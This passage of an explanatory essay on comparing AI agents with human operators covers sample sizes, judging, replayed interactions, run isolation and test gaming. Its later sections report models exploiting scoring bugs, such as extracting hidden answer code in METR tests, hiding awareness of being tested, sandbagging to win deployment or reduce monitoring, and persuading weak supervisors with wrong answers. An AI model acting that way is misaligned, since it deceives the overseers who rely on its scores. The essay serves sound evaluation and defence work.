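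Halving the margin roughly quadruples the work, which makes a generous one tempting. Medicine has used such margins for much longer than AI evaluation has. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 points among 58 trials that used a difference in percentages, and the middle half of the margins fell between 3 and 10. A 10-point margin is fairly lenient by that standard. *Superiority and non-inferiority* recommends using the smallest difference that clinicians and patients would consider important. The telephone company could similarly ask how many extra unresolved calls would cancel out what it saves by using the agent.

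The 5 per cent error rate is also a choice. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to these trials, requires the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference to lie above the margin. That amounts to a one-sided error rate of 2.5 per cent and raises the number of attempts needed in each arm from 260 to about 330.

### Several attempts by each operator

These figures assume that every attempt is independent. But if one clerk does five refunds and is unusually good at them, all five will tend to succeed, so they provide less information than five refunds by five different clerks. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between operators. With *m* attempts by each operator, the evaluator has to multiply the number of attempts by

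1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If each operator makes five attempts and the correlation is 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, which raises the number of attempts from 260 to 468. Even a correlation of 0.2 implies considerable differences in skill. If operators succeed 70 per cent of the time on average, their individual success rates have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

| Attempts by each operator | Multiplier | Human attempts needed | Operators needed |
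|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 260 | 260 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 468 | 94 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 1,248 | 63 |
| 40 | 8.8 | 2,288 | 58 |

*For a correlation of 0.2, a 10-point margin and a true success rate of 70 per cent on both sides.*

Extra attempts by the same people soon add little. At this correlation, one operator's attempts provide no more information than five independent attempts (1/ρ), however many refunds the operator processes. If the agent also makes only 260 attempts, the evaluator needs at least 52 operators.

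An agent's repeated attempts at the same task can also be correlated. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) assumes a correlation of about 0.2 between such attempts when planning its experiments. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes an agent keeps for itself, the measured correlation among ten runs on the same fact was 0.077. That gives a multiplier of 1.69, which raised the number of runs needed per group from 97 to 164. Because the multiplier depends so much on ρ, ρ is worth estimating in a small pilot.

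By running an agent on a benchmark many times, an evaluator can be fairly sure how it does on those tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures fit a rule of thumb in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which is 16 × (standard deviation/gap)² runs for each agent, if scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. But as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains, results vary both because some tasks are harder and because an agent is inconsistent on the same task. More runs only average out the inconsistency, so to predict how the agent will handle next month's refunds, the evaluator has to test it on a larger number of different refunds.

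When new tasks are plentiful, the agent can make a larger share of the attempts, since its attempts usually cost less than a person's. If it attempts 1,000 different refunds, the operators need only about 270 attempts, or 54 people making five each. Even 54 people is far more than most performance tests have used. PaperBench had eight human participants, and AppSci-Bench had two for each task. Tests of that size can detect a very large gap, but they can't establish parity within 10 points.

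### Finding no difference

A small test will often find no statistically significant difference between an agent and people, which is easy to misread as a tie. If the agent succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts and the operators in 7 of 10, the difference isn't significant. But its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 62 percentage points worse for the agent to 22 points better, so the agent could be far worse than the operators or clearly better.

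In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) made the mistake of using a pass rule that is easier to meet with fewer judges. They showed judges pairs of videos, one of a person and one of an AI agent moving to a target in a video game, and asked which moved more like a human. An agent passed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the median judge's accuracy included 50 per cent. With fewer judges, the interval is wider and more likely to include 50 per cent.

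Two older agents failed the test. Judges had a median accuracy of 83 per cent against each, so they could spot some machines. A new agent passed, with a median accuracy of exactly 50 per cent among 92 judges. When the researchers repeated the analysis with random groups of 50 judges, the interval ran on average from 44 to 63 per cent. The interval always included 50, which they took as confirmation, but the average interval also included 60.

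The median can also be exactly 50 per cent when the judges are detecting a real difference, because each judge saw only six pairs, and a judge who is right 55 per cent of the time will most often get three of the six right. All 92 judges watched the same six pairs, so the study is much better evidence about those recordings than about how the agent moves in general. The new agent was probably harder to spot than its predecessors, but showing that judges couldn't tell it from a person would require many more recordings and an interval that lies entirely below a chosen limit.

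A developer can make the same mistake in a safety test, where it matters more, by reporting that an agent "did not match" expert intruders because the test failed to show non-inferiority. With ten attempts on each side, the test would fail to show it for almost any agent, including a very dangerous one. To claim that the agent is worse than the experts, the developer has to show that the whole interval for the difference lies below zero.

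### A judge who may ask anything

Sample-size formulas assume that the same test can be run again, which is difficult with Ng's judge. The judge's freedom to follow up on a suspicious answer is the main advantage over a fixed benchmark, but a second judge would ask different questions, and even the same judge might treat the next agent differently.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, describes tests in a virtual playroom where people gave agents instructions and judged how well the agents carried them out. It reports that people gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which makes weak agents look closer to strong ones than they are.

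A fixed scoring guide removes some of the variation. For the help line, it would specify before the test whether a case counts as resolved when the customer gets the right refund but a wrong explanation. Some of DeepMind's raters failed attempts because the player had typed an unnecessary message, or because the potted plants in a row were lying on their sides. A guide can't cover every such case, but judges can record new rulings and apply them to everybody.

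Several judges should then score some of the same work, so that the evaluator can measure their agreement. Simple percentages can mislead here. Two judges who each pass a random 90 per cent of cases will agree on 82 per cent of them without looking at the work. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The two careless judges get a kappa of 0, while perfect agreement gives 1. Two of the researchers on Milani and colleagues' study used kappa when they sorted the judges' explanations into categories such as smooth movement and avoiding collisions. They refined the categories together until they reached 0.84 on one sample, then got 0.78 on new material. The second figure is the fairer one, because people who write a guide around a set of examples will naturally agree on those examples.

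High agreement between judges doesn't make a result reliable if they all share a mistake or if one person chose all the tasks. Mitropolsky and colleagues found that their ranking of language models changed when a different model did the judging. An evaluator who uses one judge learns only how the agent does with that judge. It is safer to have several judges who each devise their own tasks, and to report how much the result varies between them. Another evaluator could then repeat the procedure with different tasks and expect a similar result.

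A test can be repeated more closely with a task generator, a program that produces new tasks from a starting number called a seed. In a refund test, the seed could determine the customer, the contract and the billing error. The evaluator can publish the program but hide the seeds until the test is over, so that outsiders can check beforehand what kinds of task to expect and rebuild the exact tasks afterwards. However, the generator can only make the kinds of task its programmer thought of, so it lacks some of the flexibility of a free judge. Some seeds may also produce harder tasks by chance, so new operators should do some of the old tasks along with the new ones.

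The agent has to stay fixed as well. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by at least 35 points when only the harness changed, so evaluators need to report the exact model version, settings, prompt and harness code with each result. A company can still withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 before the longer Turing-test games. After that nobody can repeat the test, but new judges can rescore the original sessions if the evaluator kept full recordings.

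### Replaying recorded interactions

DeepMind also used its playroom for a method that preserves some of the freedom of live questioning. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes the playroom, a simulated set of rooms with toys and furniture. One player, the setter, looked around and typed an instruction or question, and another, the solver, had to carry it out or answer. An agent playing the solver controlled its virtual body much as the human players did, with mouse-like movements to look around, keys to walk and an action to grab things.

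The researchers collected 610,608 human games and used most of them to train agents. The instructions varied because each setter saw only a rough prompt, such as to ask for an object to be lifted, and improvised the rest. In one game the setter asked for "the object next to the magenta table", apparently meaning a red aeroplane, and the solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to it. The game counted as a success. It would be hard to anticipate such cases when writing a scoring program, so people watched the videos and marked each attempt as a success or failure.

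To test an agent without a live setter, the researchers replayed the setter's recorded actions from games they had kept out of training. The best agent succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time with replayed setters and 59.0 per cent with live human setters, which suggests that replay changed the results little. However, the researchers had left out two kinds of prompt that needed the setter to react, such as asking the solver to hand something over. Human solvers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

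*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* introduced the Standardised Test Suite, which contains 160 situations from recorded human games, ten in each of 16 categories. The agent first goes through the recorded events without control over its actions, then takes over at a set moment, such as when the instruction arrives. The team recorded ten continuations of each situation, or 1,600 per agent, and human raters marked the moment of success or failure in each video.

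Scoring replays took less than a sixth of the human hours that live evaluation did. Live evaluation used about 2,200 five-minute sessions for each agent, or some 183 hours of play. Replay scores also agreed with live scores better than the automatic methods did, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for tasks with programmed checks and 0.46 for a measure of how well the agent predicted human actions.

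The 1,600 continuations provide less evidence than 1,600 independent attempts would, because ten start from each of the 160 situations. If the correlation within a situation were 0.2, they would provide about as much evidence as 570 independent attempts. This matters for predicting how an agent would do in new situations, but not much for comparing two agents on these 160.

The human results deserve more caution. The average human scored about 73 per cent on the suite, and the best agents had roughly reached that level, but experts could get close to 100. When the team reviewed 100 human results marked as failures, it found that 25 contained no attempt at the task and another 34 failed for reasons such as clumsiness or running out of time. The other 41 were marked as failures because raters made mistakes or were too strict, or because the answers were ambiguous. An evaluator who used 73 per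 cent as the human baseline would therefore be comparing the agent partly with people who hadn't attempted the task and with results that had been rated wrongly.

Replay could help the telephone company let judges ask whatever they like and still keep the test repeatable. For example, a judge might question an early version of the agent live and discover that it gives account details to a caller who cries. The evaluator would save the state of the call just before that moment and have every later agent and operator take over from there. The discovery would become a permanent test item, and another judge could look for new weaknesses.

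Replay works only if the evaluator can restore everything to its exact state at the moment the agent takes over, which is feasible in a simulation but not on a live help line. The recorded caller also can't respond to anything new. In the Standardised Test Suite, the setter stood still after the agent took over, which rules out a real conversation. The team suggested using a trained agent to play the setter, but then the result would also depend on how well that agent behaves. The simulation could also wait for slow agents. The team's best agent was too large to play live, so in a matched-operator test, replay would have given it time that the operators didn't have.

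A follow-up, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reused the method with 162 situations taken at random from games between humans and agents. Agents trained with human feedback did better than agents trained only to imitate people, even much larger ones. Agents trained on six tasks with programmed checks scored badly, presumably because they couldn't cope with the variety of people's requests. The replays therefore revealed a weakness that the programmed checks would have missed.

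### Judges learned from data

Even with replay, people have to watch every attempt, so the 2020 playroom study trained a model to predict their verdicts from the video and the instruction. People had marked 93 per cent of the human attempts at following instructions as successful, so a model that always answered "success" would have been right on 93 per cent of them. The study therefore scored the model by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that the model identifies correctly. Always answering "success" scores 50 per cent on this measure.

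The model reached 82.2 per cent on human attempts but only 62.5 per cent on those of the best agent. Additional human raters reached about 90 per cent on a mixture of human and agent attempts. Yet across many versions of the agent, the success rates the model predicted closely followed those that people gave, with an *R*² of 0.923, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit can be this close despite errors in single verdicts because those errors partly cancel out in an average, and because the agents ranged from nearly useless to fairly good. Ranking such agents is much easier than telling whether one is within 10 points of people. The drop from 82.2 to 62.5 per cent is a particular problem for a matched-operator test because the judge has to apply the same standard to people and agents.

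In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) trained models to tell human players from agents. Milani and colleagues later used the same test. Sixty people in two groups watched pairs of videos of a character travelling to a target in a commercial video game. When one video showed a human player and the other an agent, one group picked the human 84 per cent of the time and the other group 77 per cent.

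The researchers trained six kinds of classifier to tell human players from agents, then compared the classifiers' answers with the majority view of the human judges. The best two matched the majority 85 per cent of the time on pairs of a human and an agent. The majority had been right about all of these pairs, so this figure is also the classifiers' accuracy. Both classifiers used only the character's position at each moment, and they did better than those that used video, probably because the video classifiers had memorised details of a small training set.

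When both videos showed agents, the classifiers couldn't reliably predict which one people would prefer. They could tell whether something was human but couldn't measure how human it seemed. People preferred an agent that received a coarse image of its surroundings to one that received only numbers, but that preference varied, from 78 per cent in one group to 62 per cent in the other. The researchers suspect that the other videos each group watched had influenced its standard.

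Devlin and colleagues advised against using the classifiers to reward agents during training, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier. Two years later, Milani and colleagues instead gave their agent finer turning controls and penalised wild camera movements, collisions and slow progress. The new agent reached the target about as quickly as the older ones, so the improvement was in how it moved, and part of that improvement came from changing the interface. They returned to human judges to test the result.

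More recent evaluations have tried general-purpose language models as judges, including to grade freelance work. These models need no special training for each test. As with DeepMind's model, though, the evaluator has to compare their verdicts with people's verdicts on both human and agent work, and look for errors that favour either humans or agents.

### When a run is over

For office software, many evaluators have avoided the judging problem by writing programs that inspect the computer's final state. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, restores a virtual machine from a saved snapshot before each task and checks its state afterward. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) point out in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* that even a correct checker can run too early, or inspect something an earlier run has changed.

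A run has outcome finality when nothing still happening can change its result. It has cross-unit separation when it can't affect the starting conditions or result of another run. If an agent refunds a duplicate charge and the refund goes through overnight, a checker that looks when the agent stops will record a failure. Waiting until morning makes the result final but doesn't separate the runs, because the refund remains in the billing system and a clerk who gets the same customer next will find no duplicate charge to correct.

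Their experiment replayed identical actions under different scoring rules. The actions asked a service to write a value, and the service did so after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. When the researchers checked the result as soon as the service acknowledged the request, 50 of 200 runs succeeded, all of them without a delay. When they waited for the write to finish, all 200 succeeded. When two runs shared the service, the first changed the result of the second in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when each run had its own storage, or when the researchers waited for the write to finish, restored the service and checked it before the second run.

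Casheekar and Tangirala built the delays into the experiment, so these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs elsewhere. They cite two real incidents. OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, described an agent that used public services during an evaluation and rebuilt its tools across short-lived test environments. The UK AI Security Institute found that an agent in a cyber test had left instructions and files that later runs discovered and used. Runs connected like this aren't separate evidence of ability, because a success rate of 70 per cent could come from one successful run whose notes helped all the others.

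Published descriptions seldom let a reader rule this out. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed ten test protocols, including OSWorld and SWE-bench. Eight clearly explained how they reset the environment or why they kept its state, but only three gave clear evidence that runs were separate. Six didn't mention what happens to unfinished operations. Only one reviewer classified the protocols, and the review covers what is documented, so the private software may have safeguards that these counts miss.

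Their remedy is a record of open effects, meaning operations or resources that might outlast the run. For each one, the evaluator notes what started it, its status when the agent stopped, and whether another run could reach it. The evaluator then waits for it to finish, or cancels it and confirms that it has stopped. If neither is possible, the result stays unresolved. Runs that remain connected should count as one group, just as five attempts by one operator do not count as five people.

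In a matched-operator test, the agent and the operators can also affect each other's results, for instance when a clerk leaves a helpful note in a customer's file and the agent reads it the next day. Separate copies of the billing system prevent this. The evaluator can clear the agent's memory before every case, but clerks will remember the cases they have seen, so each clerk needs unseen cases in a random order. If the clerks improve over the day and the agent is never allowed to, the evaluator should either let the agent keep its notes or compare it with the clerks' first attempts.

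## Keeping the test from being gamed

Separate copies of the billing system stop the agent and the clerks from accidentally affecting each other. The evaluator also has to plan for people who want a particular result, and for agents that have learnt to score well in ways nobody intended. A developer selling a help-line agent gains if it scores high on help-line work and low on a test of its skill at fraud.

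| Threat | Usual effect | How it shows | What counters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning to known tasks | Agent looks better | Scores fall on new tasks that people find equally hard | Private tasks, used once |
| Human mannerisms that sway judges | Agent looks better | Marks change when somebody rewrites the same work in a neutral style | Scoring outcomes instead of manner |
| Exploiting the scorer | Agent looks better | The score is high but the work is missing or wrong | Reviewing the logs under a fixed rule on cheating |
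| Hidden human help | Agent looks better | Results worsen when many copies run at once | Running the agent on the evaluator's own machines |
| Operators secretly using AI | Agent looks worse | Long passages appear on the screen all at once | Screen recordings and supplied computers |
| Weak human baseline | Agent looks better | Operators do worse than ordinary staff do | Independent recruitment |
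| Sandbagging | Agent looks worse | Scores jump after training on a few correct examples | Testing a copy after such training |

### Ng's case for tasks nobody has seen

Ng points out that benchmarks such as GPQA and SWE-bench fix their questions in advance. Developers then tune their models to the published questions, at least indirectly, for instance by keeping whichever changes raise the score. They can't tune for tasks that the judge keeps secret until the test, so a pass should reflect a broader ability.

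Good evidence supports his complaint about published questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited a set of 500 real software problems that the industry had used since 2024 to track progress in coding. The problems come from public projects, which many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. For certain problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem statement word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited one problem's description and fix when given only the problem's identification number.

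The audit also found that the scoring was often wrong. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't, such as a function with a particular name. In 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

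The faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the full 500, so a model with no inside knowledge would have struggled to score much above 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, but some of that came from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included both a parameter missing from the description and the software version that had introduced it.

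OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of Pro's tasks are broken. Yet leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3 must come from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Others test for a hidden requirement, which a model may have guessed or already known.

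Ng's judge would help with both memorised answers and faulty tests. Secrecy keeps the answers out of the training data, and a judge who reads the code can accept a correct fix whatever the function is called. In its first audit, OpenAI similarly favours tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade, as in GDPVal, a benchmark of professional work, though it concedes that this takes a lot of resources.

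### How the secrecy wears off

A judge who has to invent 40 calls in an afternoon will reuse ideas. If the judge picks at random from 20 kinds of awkward caller each time, the 40 calls will include, on average, about 87 per cent of those kinds (1 − (19/20)⁴⁰). A developer who sees the logs from that afternoon will then know most of what the judge will ask the next agent.

Developers can often see the logs, because many leading models run on their developers' own servers. ARC Prize's semi-private games reach the companies this way. Human operators can also talk about the test. The safest policy is to treat a task as public once anybody has attempted it.

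Human operators make it easier to measure how much has leaked, because their results help show whether new calls are harder than old ones. Suppose the agent resolves 80 per cent of the old calls but only 65 per cent of a new set. If operators who have seen neither set resolve 70 per cent of both, the new calls are probably no harder, and the agent's 15-point drop probably comes from tuning to the old ones.

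Developers can also prepare an agent for a whole type of task without seeing any of the judge's tasks. For the help line, a developer could build a simulated telephone company and train the agent on a million invented calls. Developers may have done similar training for SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI found much less memorised material there than in the older benchmark, but scores still more than tripled in eight months. Real progress, faulty tests and training on similar tasks could all have contributed, and the audits don't show how much each did.

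The telephone company needn't mind if an agent learnt help-line work from simulations, since it can still do the work, but such training weakens a claim that the agent is general. Ng's published example is a call centre, so a developer hoping to pass his test would sensibly train for that first. A judge who wants evidence of generality should therefore wait until the developer has frozen the model, then choose the line of work from a long list of jobs. Ng's argument holds for particular tasks as long as they are new, but extending it to the type of task requires that the developer not know the type in advance either.

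### Judges who like a human touch

The Loebner Prize was a competition that ran Turing's test, and Ng says that fooling its judges required simulated typing errors, perhaps even more than intelligence. Persona prompts and the game bots of BotPrize worked in a similar way. These tricks matter most to an identification verdict, but they can also affect a performance verdict when judges read the agent's own words. For example, a judge may score a warm, slightly clumsy apology to a customer higher than a flawless one that sounds like a machine, even if both customers got the same refund.

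The evaluator can check for this by having an editor rewrite a sample of the agent's and the operators' cases in the same neutral style, without changing what anyone did, and having new judges score them. If the agent's lead shrinks, some of its marks came from manner. Where customers care about manner, the evaluator should score it separately, preferably using ratings from the people who took part in the calls.

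### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on its usual suite of software tasks and got three very different estimates. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same harness.

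| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* calculates that the longest estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The shortest is under a day and a half. All three estimates are based on the same attempts by the model.

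Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes overstates it, because a model that finds an answer hasn't shown that it can work it out. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

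METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

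METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Settings may matter too, since *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak tendency for models to exploit tasks more often when they reason for longer. The size of this effect differed substantially between models.

### One rule on cheating for agents and people

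A matched-operator test needs a rule for scoring cheating before it begins, because that rule can determine whether the agent passes. Suppose the agent and the operators attempt the same 100 refunds. The operators complete 60 and the non-inferiority margin is 5 percentage points, so the agent needs 55 per cent to pass, ignoring sampling error. It completes 50 honestly, gets another 20 past the checker by exploiting a bug, and fails 30. The agent passes with 70 per cent if the exploits count as completions, but fails with 50 per cent if they count as failures.

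The agent fails the test with 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, but passes with 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the 20 attempts that involved cheating, the agent has 50 successes out of 80, or 62.5 per cent, and passes. An evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing these numbers can therefore decide whether the agent passes.

Discarding the agent's cheated runs can also bias the comparison if the operators' runs on the same tasks are kept. Suppose the agent cheated on the hardest refunds, and the operators completed only 5 of those 20 but 55 of the other 80, or about 69 per cent. The agent looked 2.5 points better when its results on 80 refunds were compared with the operators' results on all 100, but on the same 80 it is about 6 points worse. An evaluator who drops a task for one side must therefore drop it for the other.

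People cheat as well, for instance by using a chatbot that the rules forbid. If the evaluator discards a clerk's dishonest attempts but marks the agent's as failures, the comparison favours the clerk. At METR, Kwa and colleagues left out human attempts that used banned AI tools, while the organisation's standard method marks an agent's cheating as failure. This difference matters little when the human attempts are used only to time the tasks, but it would distort a comparison of success rates.

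If a test is meant to show that the agent can replace clerks, cheating by either the agent or the human operators should count as failure, because the customer gets no money from a refund that exists only in the checker's records. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the evaluator should also publish the result with cheating counted as success, because a real intruder wouldn't follow the rules and breaking into a scoring program may take some of the same skill as breaking into other systems.

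The agent and the operators should get the same instructions about what is forbidden. Some cases will still be doubtful, such as when a test-taker finds a forgotten menu that issues refunds in bulk. Reviewers should decide whether that was cheating or good work without knowing who did it, then apply the ruling to everyone.

### Hidden helpers and convenient baselines

If a developer's staff secretly help the agent with difficult calls, the test measures their work as well as the agent's. Long pauses before good answers might be a sign of this, but slow software causes pauses too. Evaluators get better evidence by running the agent on their own machines, with outside connections closed or recorded. If the model has to stay on the developer's servers, they can start several hundred calls at once, more than a hidden team could easily handle, and see whether the success rate falls. Evaluators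 can test a product that openly includes a human supervisor as it is, but they should mention the supervisor when reporting the result and offer the human operators one too.

If the rules ban AI assistants, the evaluator can record operators' screens and supply computers that block chatbots. A large bonus for speed gives operators an incentive to break the ban. If the evaluator can't enforce the ban, giving every operator the same assistant and reporting this is more honest than publishing a "without AI" baseline that nobody can verify.

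A developer can also get the result it wants through its choice of operators, even if it reports truthfully who they were. Before the test, the evaluator should write down who the operators are meant to represent, and somebody with no stake in the result should recruit them. It also helps to include some cases for which the company knows its staff's usual success rate. If staff resolve 80 per cent of these cases and the recruits resolve 55 per cent, the recruits are too weak a baseline for a claim about replacing staff.

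### Recognising a test through the same screen

Sharing an interface controls what the agent and the operators can see and do, but it doesn't hide that they are being tested. The operators know because they were recruited, and an agent can work it out from what is on the screen. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that each generation of its models notices tests more easily. The signs include invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction. Models can recognise even simulations that OpenAI builds from real, anonymised conversations.

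Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it by showing 12 models transcripts from a set of 746 (413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use) and asking whether each came from a test. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

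A realistic task can look useful to a model and still be recognisable as a test. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 transcripts from GDPVal and a small version of SWE-bench. When asked about the motivation behind them, it almost always answered that somebody wanted a practical task done, but it identified a benchmark about nine times in ten when asked where they came from. The researchers treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because the question itself hints at what to look for.

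Noticing a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, that added a line telling the model its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The share for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. If the result holds up, newer models may cheat less in an obvious test than they would in real work.

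Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026, that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real cases from OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

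The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8 per cent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers matched the test to real cases only roughly, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, an agent in a staged fraud test could make the same kind of mistake and decide that the evaluator wants to see it refuse, while the investigators beside it know they are supposed to steal the money.

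Evaluators can reduce the problem by using real records, making the simulated programs behave consistently, and comparing the agent's results with logs of its ordinary work. Mixing staged calls with genuine ones would hide the tests better, but the evaluator would then have to contain any harm to real customers. Reading the agent's reasoning for signs of awareness isn't enough. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 per cent.

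### When a low score is the desired result

Sandbagging matters less in a commercial test because nearly everyone involved wants the agent to do well. If the refund agent holds back, its developer loses a sale and the telephone company keeps its clerks. If the company has underestimated the agent, it can correct that later with a trial on real work.

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can lead to a quicker release with fewer safeguards. If the score is misleadingly low, people may discover this only after the agent has done harm. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, considers it possible that models could underperform on such tests, either because humans instruct them to or because they choose to. A misaligned model might do so to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce monitoring.

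Sandbagging makes a low score much less reassuring. Suppose 30 of 100 models have a dangerous capability, and a test detects it in 90 per cent of those that try their best. The low scorers are 3 dangerous models and 70 harmless ones, so about 4 per cent are dangerous. If half of the dangerous models hold back, the low scorers include 16.5 dangerous models on average, or about 19 per cent. A high score is equally strong evidence in both cases, provided the evaluator has ruled out cheating, because a model can't demonstrate a skill it lacks.

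Psychologists have a check for people who fake poor memory. On 100 questions with two possible answers each, someone who guesses will get about 50 right and has less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting 35 or fewer. A person who scores that badly probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform tended to favour answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones, so the check is unreliable for them. It also can't be used on tasks like answering a help line or breaking into a network, where guessing has no expected score.

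In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, training some of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team had to identify which ones. It classified only one of the five correctly by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. When it could also train the models, it still got only two right.

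Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every model that was holding back. Some honest models improved too, so improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. For an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, the improved score is the relevant one either way.

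The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports on a later study in which training on ten verified answers recovered between 83 and 99 per cent of a sandbagging model's performance in mathematics, science and programming. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a supervisor approves, almost always failed on its own. The model learnt to convince its weaker supervisors with wrong answers.

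A matched-operator test also produces material for this kind of training, because every operator who succeeds leaves a recording of how to do the task through the same interface the agent uses. The evaluator could train a copy of the agent on a few of these recordings, then test it on different cases. The evaluator would need the developer's permission to train the model and would have to guard the copy, which may be more dangerous than the original.

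The method is also less certain for real agents than these results suggest. In both studies, researchers had trained the models to hold back, and the tasks had checkable answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be harder to restore in a model that sandbags without having been trained to. For now, an evaluator who finds that an agent falls short of expert intruders should report whether anyone tried training it to restore its performance, and how much its score rose.

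## Comparing matched tests with text-only and narrow benchmarks

Recruiting operators, hiding tasks and guarding against cheating take far more effort than marking a list of questions. This is worthwhile only if the result differs from what we would have concluded from a simpler test. Researchers have compared AI with people in network security, persuasion and freelance work, and have tested how much AI helps novices in a biology laboratory. None of these studies is a complete matched-operator test, but each reproduces enough of the real working conditions to be compared with a simpler benchmark.

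### Ten professionals on a university network

Many AI security benchmarks, including Cybench, use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a small practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead used a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's consent. Students and staff depended on the network throughout the study.

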